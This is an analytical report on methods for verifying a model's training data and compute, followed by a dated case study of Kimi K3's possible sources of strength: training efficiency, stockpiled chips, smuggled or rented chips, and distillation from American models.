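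*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a first check that takes less computation than repeating segments of the training run. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data the developer says came immediately before it. Testing 1 percent of the data exposes invented checkpoints and skipped data. The check can't reveal extra data that the developer left out of the transcript, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test. Repeating segments can reveal extra data, but it may miss a modest amount confined to a few segments. That is a serious weakness for detecting distillation, where a few billion tokens can matter in a run of many trillions.

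In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) deal with this using software that logs a signed entry for every update during training and replays a random 1 percent of the updates. A developer that slipped undeclared text into 100 updates would have a 63 percent chance of getting caught, rising to 99 percent at 460 updates. The fast version assumes that the developer can't forge or modify a disguised program running on its own machines.

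For fine-tuning, where a developer adapts an existing model, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) looks most closely at training steps with unusual changes in error or weights. This cut audit time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with altered learning rates (how much each step changes the weights). But it made the audit 38 percent slower when the cheater had skipped updates and the records looked normal.

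Replays normally differ slightly from the original because chips round differently. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used a fixed order for the additions so that anyone can reproduce each training step exactly, even on another brand of chip. Their company, Gensyn, owns the software. Training took about five times as much computing time as usual. At that rate, V4 Pro's pretraining would have taken about 40 million H800 hours instead of 7.9 million.

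| Method | Largest model tested (parameters) | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.3 percent of training compute, plus any repeated segments |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About 5 times normal training |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Training up to 1.19 times slower |
| Xia and colleagues | 14 billion for replays alone, 7 billion for a full audit; fine-tuning only | Depends on how many steps the auditor repeats |

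V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and has many more in total, which makes it far larger than any model in these tests. Choi and colleagues' full method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix the data in advance. The method also requires the auditor to see confidential data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing such checks in a data centre that both sides trust.

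A verified transcript would establish how much compute the final run took and which text the model was trained on, but not who wrote the text. A developer could declare answers from a rival's model as its own synthetic data. Liu and Sharma's system can check whether a particular text was in the training data, so an examiner with the rival's account records could search for the answers the rival had sent, though an exact search would miss any that had been paraphrased.

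The transcript also wouldn't identify the chips. A method that gives the same result on all hardware, such as Donaghy and colleagues', removes even the small differences in results that might have identified them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes chips that would occasionally save part of their memory, ideally with a signature, which could link a run to particular hardware. In 2025, the paper estimated that this mechanism was one to five years away.

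An audit of the final run also wouldn't cover the experiments behind it, so it would miss any smuggled chips used in them. Nguyen and colleagues say their method doesn't verify how a scientist arrived at the training recipe.

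## A worked case: Kimi K3, July to December 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company with Alibaba among its largest investors, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights and a technical report on 27 July. Within weeks, officials, reporters and analysts had offered all five explanations for its strength. They did much of their arguing before outsiders had the evidence to judge it.

### 16 July: strong scores and few details

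On launch day, anyone could try K3 on Moonshot's website and read the launch post, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026). The post gave K3's total parameter count, 2.8 trillion, and a long table of scores. It didn't give the number of active parameters, the amount of training data or the type of chip Moonshot trained K3 on. Moonshot admitted that K3 trailed the two strongest American models on the market, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

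The first four rows below show scores from the launch post, in percent. The last row is an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, with the figures that codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, lists:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
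| DeepSWE (software) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 55.7 |

Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum reasoning effort, but it listed the leading American models at their highest settings too, so effort probably doesn't explain the result. The agent software differed from test to test. K3 scored 67.3 percent on DeepSWE with a neutral program instead of Moonshot's own, so the software hardly mattered on that test. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 used 21 percent fewer output tokens on its tests than K2.6, Moonshot's model from April, so K3 didn't improve on K2.6 by reasoning for longer. At $0.94 per task, K3 cost nearly as much to run as Sol and over twenty times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

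K3 also ranked first on WebDev Arena, where people choose between web pages from two unnamed models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month lead CAISI had measured over DeepSeek in April might have collapsed. But building attractive web pages is a narrow skill, and broader measures put K3 further behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, reported a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that fell exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. That put K3 between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. thezvi also reported that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the gap at eight months. In Lambert and Brand's podcast *Open models recap*, Florian Brand, who used K3 for programming, put it at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

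A model on the existing trend needs no new explanation, but Moonshot could still have benefited from rented chips, smuggled chips or American models' outputs, because the trend already includes whatever earlier Chinese models gained from them. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a six-month lag reduces the compute to be explained by a factor of 1.7, and an eight-month lag by 2.1. The calculation can't go further because Anthropic hasn't published the compute used for Opus 4.6 or 4.7.

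Scores from before 27 July are also less reliable than tests on the published weights, because until then testers could reach K3 only through services that Moonshot controlled. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. If those included test requests, outside testers could not have known that some of the answers they scored came from Claude.

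### 22 July: the White House accusation

Six days after the launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Stan reported. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, which no Chinese company could lawfully buy.

The servers that Moonshot supposedly acquired would count as hidden hardware if they were in China, but Kratsios didn't say where they were. The GB300s in Thailand would count as rented cloud if Moonshot paid their owner for access, an arrangement the US government still tolerated in practice. The word "likely" also leaves open whether Moonshot trained K3, or anything else, on either group of chips.

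Stan's article presented Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as disagreeing with the White House. Huang disagreed about how to respond, because he wanted the United States to embrace Chinese AI. His view on that has no bearing on whether Moonshot had the chips.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Fable 5, on a large scale. The Next Web noted that he gave no evidence. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, then called the alleged distillation a heist but added no evidence. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts replied that the accusations were "political" and "reckless" and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That argument concerns whether distillation counts as theft, so it doesn't help establish whether Moonshot did it.

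An outsider on 22 July therefore had an official's word, a set of scores and no weights to test.

### The fifteen-day argument

The best-known reply was a post on X on 23 July by Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee writing for himself and not for the company. He wrote that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a new frontier model in 15 days.

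He was right about most of the model. Moonshot couldn't have designed and pretrained K3 in 15 days. In October 2025, it had published Kimi Linear, a small model that tested K3's main form of attention. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traces K3 to months of work on architecture and training methods that Moonshot's chief executive, Zhilin Yang, described in a March 2026 talk.

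But distillation usually happens after pretraining and needs far less compute. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. Training K3 on that much text would take:

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 2,000 hours on one H800, or two hours on a thousand. Moonshot could have trained on Fable's answers within the fifteen days if it had collected them fast enough.

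The order of K3's post-training makes a large contribution from Fable less likely. According to codepointer, Moonshot first trained the model on worked examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine versions, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. Finally, a single model learned from all nine. A rival's answers would normally enter with the worked examples, so Moonshot would have had to fit the later stages into the same two weeks. It could have used Fable later, for example to grade answers, but Fable would then have had less time to affect the model.

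Xian counted from the day Fable became public, so any earlier access would have given Moonshot more time. His reply also leaves out Anthropic's older models. In February, five months before K3's launch, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. Even if Moonshot got nothing useful from Fable, it could have trained K3 on output from earlier versions of Claude.

The launch post shows that Moonshot, or someone testing on its behalf, used Fable before K3 came out. It reports Fable's results on several agent benchmarks in the same test software as K3's, including averages over three runs of one test. Developers routinely test rivals' models for comparison, so some of the traffic that a provider attributes to a competitor may come from such tests. Counting exchanges isn't enough to distinguish these tests from data collection.

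### What distillation leaves unexplained

Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", as quoted by The Decoder. That seems right, because a rival's answers don't provide a new architecture or a pretrained model. Distillation could still have contributed substantially. thezvi thought that distillation from Claude clearly explained some of K3's strength, but not close to all of it.

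Nathan Lambert was more sceptical. On the podcast with Brand, he said that many opinions about distillation were bad and discussed other reasons for the Chinese developers' progress. They may turn money into compute, data and talent more efficiently, partly because catching up costs less than pushing the frontier. He also thought they had much more compute than when they trained their previous generation, and Brand added that they were buying more training data from outside companies. Neither had figures for how much each factor contributed.

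K3's uneven scores don't settle whether it was trained on Claude's outputs. *Kimi K3*, as summarised by arxiviq, reports that the model found 16 previously unknown security flaws in open-source software but failed to produce a working exploit in 75 percent of one set of tests. A model trained on Claude's outputs might show this pattern because Claude refuses many requests for exploits. But the report also lists errors that have little to do with refusals, such as getting stuck in unproductive debugging and submitting work without checking it. K3 was also weak in research-level physics, scoring 23.4 percent on the CritPt test against 32.3 for Sol, and safety filters have no reason to block most physics questions.

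From 27 July, outsiders could run statistical tests on K3's weights for signs that it had learned from a teacher model. The most reliable tests compare a model with an earlier version of itself. K2.6 is a poor substitute for an earlier version of K3, because the two have different architectures and Moonshot must have pretrained them separately.

### 27 July: the size of the training run

The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model's active parameter count as 104 billion, the most important number for estimating compute. Outsiders could check this figure by rebuilding the architecture in code. Rots (2026) did so in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* and counted 104.1 billion active parameters and 2.778 trillion in total, almost exactly what Moonshot reported.

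The amount of training data is a weaker point. Neither the launch post nor the report's abstract gives a token count, and three detailed write-ups of the report don't quote one either. The estimate here therefore assumes 30 trillion tokens. That is about twice the 15.5 trillion that *Kimi K2* (2025) gives for Moonshot's model of a year earlier, and a little less than the 33 trillion DeepSeek used for V4 Pro:

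6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about twice the pretraining compute of V4 Pro and six times that of K2. The table shows how the result changes with the number of tokens, and how long 20,000 Nvidia chips would take at 35 percent utilisation. The H800, H100 and H200 have the same theoretical speed, while the H20 has 15 percent of it.

| Assumed tokens | Basis | FLOP | Days on 20,000 H800s, H100s or H200s | Days on 20,000 H20s |
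|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 16 | 108 |
| 30 trillion | Working assumption | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 31 | 209 |
| 56 trillion | 20 tokens per total parameter | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 59 | 390 |

These figures leave out attention, which adds little compute on short texts because only 24 of K3's 93 layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. By the earlier formula, attention in those layers adds about 5 percent to the compute at a length of 8,192 tokens. It would add 18 percent if all 93 layers worked this way. But Rots lists four training stages, the last with texts of up to a million tokens. At that length, attention in the 24 layers takes about six times as much compute per token as the rest of the model. If 1 percent of the training tokens came in texts that long, the total compute would rise by about 6 percent.

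The estimate also leaves out post-training, which was extensive. Moonshot created more than 51 million temporary virtual computers, or sandboxes, where the model could practise and take tests. Each of the nine specialist models needed its own reinforcement learning. The number of sandboxes can't be converted into FLOP without knowing how much text the model wrote in them.

### The 2.5-fold efficiency claim

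Moonshot says that K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. According to codepointer, the report fits a curve to training results for each set of methods, showing how prediction error falls as compute rises. K3's methods reach K2's error on held-out text with about 40% of the FLOP. Moonshot credits the architecture, data and training recipe together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

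Much of the published engineering concerns attention. In Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in 69 layers, each attention head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers instead of a growing list of earlier tokens. When a new token arrives, the head scales down the old contents, removes what the table already holds for similar tokens, and adds the new information. Reading the table takes the same amount of computation at the millionth token as at the tenth. A table this small can't preserve every detail of a long text, so the other 24 layers still use ordinary attention in compressed form.

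Another change helps information travel through the network. Layers normally pass on a running total of their outputs, which dilutes the contribution of the early layers. K3 divides its layers into blocks and lets each layer draw directly on the output of earlier blocks.

K3 also has 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses 16 of them per token, plus two that process every token. With nearly a thousand experts, the fixed-step corrections that DeepSeek's V3 used to keep its experts equally busy either adjust too slowly or overshoot. Moonshot instead uses the scores for a whole batch of tokens to calculate the correction that would give each expert an equal share. It also halves the width of the data sent to the experts, which reduces traffic between chips. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* points out how much of this builds on DeepSeek's published methods.

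The account of the methods is detailed and some of it can be inspected, but Moonshot is the only source for the 2.5-fold figure. Rots trained a version with 20 million parameters, which shows that the design works but can't confirm the savings at K3's scale. If Moonshot's improved data included a rival's answers, some of the 2.5-fold gain would also count as distillation.

Even at face value, a 2.5-fold gain is ordinary for the roughly one year between K2 and K3, since the published estimates of yearly progress discussed earlier range from 1.57-fold to tenfold. Moonshot kept pace with the field, an achievement for a company short of chips, but it didn't discover an exceptional way to save compute.

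Additional compute probably contributed more to K3's strength than better methods did. If K3 was trained on 30 trillion tokens, its pretraining took 6.2 times as much compute as K2's, and a 2.5-fold efficiency gain makes that equivalent to 15 or 16 times K2's compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for two thirds of this increase and efficiency for one third, not counting any gain from a teacher model. If Moonshot used only as many tokens as it did for K2, efficiency's share rises to 44 percent.

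Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026 that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (Fortune, 2026). Yet pretraining K3 took more than three times as much compute as pretraining K2 if the amount of data stayed the same, and even more if it grew, so Moonshot must have found additional chip time somewhere.

### Late July: 20,000 chips from Alibaba

In November 2025, a Moonshot executive said the company had trained an earlier model, K2 Thinking, on H800s, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot claims to build models with fewer high-end AI chips* (2025). In late July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips through an agreement with Alibaba, and several of its sources said they were H200s. Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock At Near Two-Month Highs* describes the cluster as both training and running Kimi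 models, so not all of it would have been available to train K3.

Alibaba told Reuters that "the alleged supply of H200 chips to Moonshot from us is completely groundless". It didn't deny supplying 20,000 Nvidia chips, and it declined to say which type they were, so its denial doesn't rule out H800s, H100s or H20s. The cluster's location is also unclear. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips from foreign owners abroad and leased the capacity to customers in China.

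The type and location would decide which explanation the cluster supports:

| If the 20,000 chips were | Explanation | Time for K3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| H800s in China | Stockpile, held by Alibaba | About a month |
| H20s in China | Lawful purchases | About seven months |
| H100s or H200s abroad | Rented cloud | About a month |
| H100s or H200s in China | Hidden hardware, at least in large part | About a month |

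Licensed H200s arrived too late to supply such a cluster. In January 2026, Beijing cleared Alibaba and two other companies to buy H200s, according to Finviz's *Alibaba Backed Moonshot AI Upgrades Its Flagship Model*, but a US official told Congress in late February that Nvidia hadn't sold any to China. As late as November, large Chinese internet companies had only about 10,000 each. If Alibaba supplied 20,000 H200s in time for K3, they were either outside China or mostly smuggled in. Alibaba therefore had a strong reason to deny the report whether or not it was true.

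H800s would fit the size of the cluster and Moonshot's earlier practice. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought about 116,000 of them, so Alibaba would have had to assign about a sixth of the national total to one customer. That is a large share, but Alibaba is one of China's largest cloud companies and an investor in Moonshot.

The launch post describes a test in which K3 and rival models had to speed up code on an H200 and on a chip from another manufacturer. This shows that Moonshot or a partner had at least one H200 available for testing, which it could have rented anywhere. It does not show whether Moonshot had access to 20,000 of them.

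### Late July: Blackwells in China

The Information, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the sources said that two Chinese companies had provided Blackwells in their own data centres. Neither company had enough, so Moonshot had to connect eight-chip servers across several sites.

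If this is accurate, the Blackwells could have reached data centres inside China only through smuggling, so they were hidden hardware even though Moonshot didn't own them.

The Information presented its report as confirming part of Kratsios's post. Both accounts say Moonshot used Blackwell chips, but they differ on an important detail, the type of server. Kratsios named the GB300, which manufacturers usually sell in racks of 72 chips. The Information described servers with eight Blackwells, which normally contain the B200 or B300. Moonshot may have used both kinds, or one of the accounts may have the chip model wrong.

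Bloomberg added that a person familiar with Moonshot's purchasing had confirmed a way of getting access to Blackwells through South-East Asia. The person didn't say whether Moonshot rented or bought the chips. Moonshot and Nvidia declined to comment. The person's claim is closer to Kratsios's statement about Thailand than to The Information's account of two Chinese companies. Loose use of the word "smuggling" adds to the confusion. Lambert said on his podcast that he counts the use of chips in Malaysia as smuggling, although renting them was mostly lawful.

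These reports are stronger evidence together if their sources are independent. As an illustration, someone might think there was a 30 percent chance that Moonshot used Blackwells for K3. If Kratsios's statement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and The Information's three sources together have a ratio of 4, the chance rises to 84 percent. If The Information's sources only repeated what US officials had told them, only Kratsios's ratio counts, and the chance rises to 56 percent. People who knew about Moonshot's training wouldn't need to get their information from US officials, so the higher figure seems more reasonable, but readers can't check who the sources were.

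### Did Moonshot need Blackwells?

With 20,000 H800s and no Blackwells, Moonshot could have pretrained K3 in about a month, or in two months if it used as many as 56 trillion tokens. K3's size is therefore no evidence that Moonshot used banned chips.

If Alibaba supplied H20s, pretraining would have taken 209 days at 35 percent utilisation. Assuming post-training took the last two months before the launch, pretraining would have had to start in October 2025, the same month Moonshot published the small model testing its new attention. H20s might reach a higher utilisation because they have plenty of memory for their speed, and at 50 percent the run would take about five months. That is still a long time to occupy every chip in a cluster that also ran Moonshot's models for customers, so with H20s alone, Moonshot would have had a strong reason to look for faster chips.

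Extra chips are more useful in either case because experiments need compute too. K3's pretraining would take about 15 million GPU-hours on H800s. If final runs made up the same share of R&D compute as at the companies that Denain and Wu studied, K3's R&D, including experiments, took between 67 and 157 million GPU-hours. Twenty thousand chips running nonstop provide 175 million GPU-hours a year, so the cluster could have covered all of that work only if Moonshot used it for little else for five to eleven months.

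Even a smaller number of Blackwells would have helped a great deal. About 3,000 B200s at 35 percent utilisation could have done K3's pretraining in three months. At 21 percent, which is more realistic for servers with slow links between them, the job would have taken about 5,000. Pretraining across several sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Reinforcement learning suits separate sites better, since one group of chips can generate answers while another updates the weights. According to codepointer, Moonshot's report says an experiment with texts of a million tokens fits on a few hundred chips, so a modest supply of Blackwells could have done much of that work.

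Bloomberg and The Information may therefore both be right. Moonshot could have pretrained K3 on Hopper chips from Alibaba and used Blackwells for experiments or post-training. The format of the published weights, MXFP4, gives little evidence of which chips Moonshot used. Blackwell chips handle MXFP4 directly, but Moonshot began training for it only after pretraining and says it chose the format to suit many kinds of hardware.

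### September to November: records and documents

In September, Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot. Some of them may have come too late for K3. OpenAI's report at the end of September concerned requests from 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's launch, so those can't have contributed to it. Moonshot probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but Anthropic's figures don't show which of them it used to train K3.

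The loan contracts that Bloomberg reported on 10 November listed Moonshot as renting advanced Nvidia chips in China for 432 million yuan (about $60 million). At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 20 to 40 million H100-hours, more than K3's pretraining needed. If the contracts are accurate, which Moonshot disputes, they support The Information's claim that Moonshot rented chips from other companies inside China. But the bank filed them three weeks after K3's launch, so Moonshot may have wanted the chips for serving customers or for its next model.

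Two days later, Will DePue published his study of chip fingerprints in model weights, and Tom's Hardware named Kimi and DeepSeek in its headline among the models allegedly trained on Blackwells. Such evidence doesn't depend on unnamed sources. It could also help resolve the disagreement over which Blackwells Moonshot used. If K3's weights pointed to a layout of 148 processing units, that would fit the eight-chip servers in The Information's account, while a layout of 152 would fit the GB300s Kratsios mentioned. Neither result would show whether the chips were in China or Thailand.

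Moonshot's next model may provide more evidence of how much K3 depended on foreign chips. According to a person close to Moonshot, the company expects much longer gaps between major releases if the November export rule cuts off its rented computing power. That forecast came out when the rule was still new and Moonshot had an interest in showing the harm the rule would do, so an actual delay would be better evidence.

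By early December, the five explanations stood as follows:

| Explanation | Status for K3 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency | Supported, but at a normal rate of progress | A published architecture that Rots could rebuild; the 2.5-fold gain over about a year is Moonshot's own figure |
| Stockpile | Possible | About 20,000 Hopper chips through Alibaba, if they were H800s; Moonshot trained K2 Thinking on H800s |
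| Hidden hardware | Supported by unnamed sources | Three people told The Information that Moonshot used Blackwells; disputed loan contracts point to chips rented inside China |
| Rented cloud | Possible for K3; supported for Moonshot in general | Kratsios on Thailand and Bloomberg's source on South-East Asia, with no record of which chips trained K3 |
| Distillation | Supported for Claude in general; unsupported for Fable as the main source | Anthropic's account records from before the launch; Fable had been public for only about two weeks |
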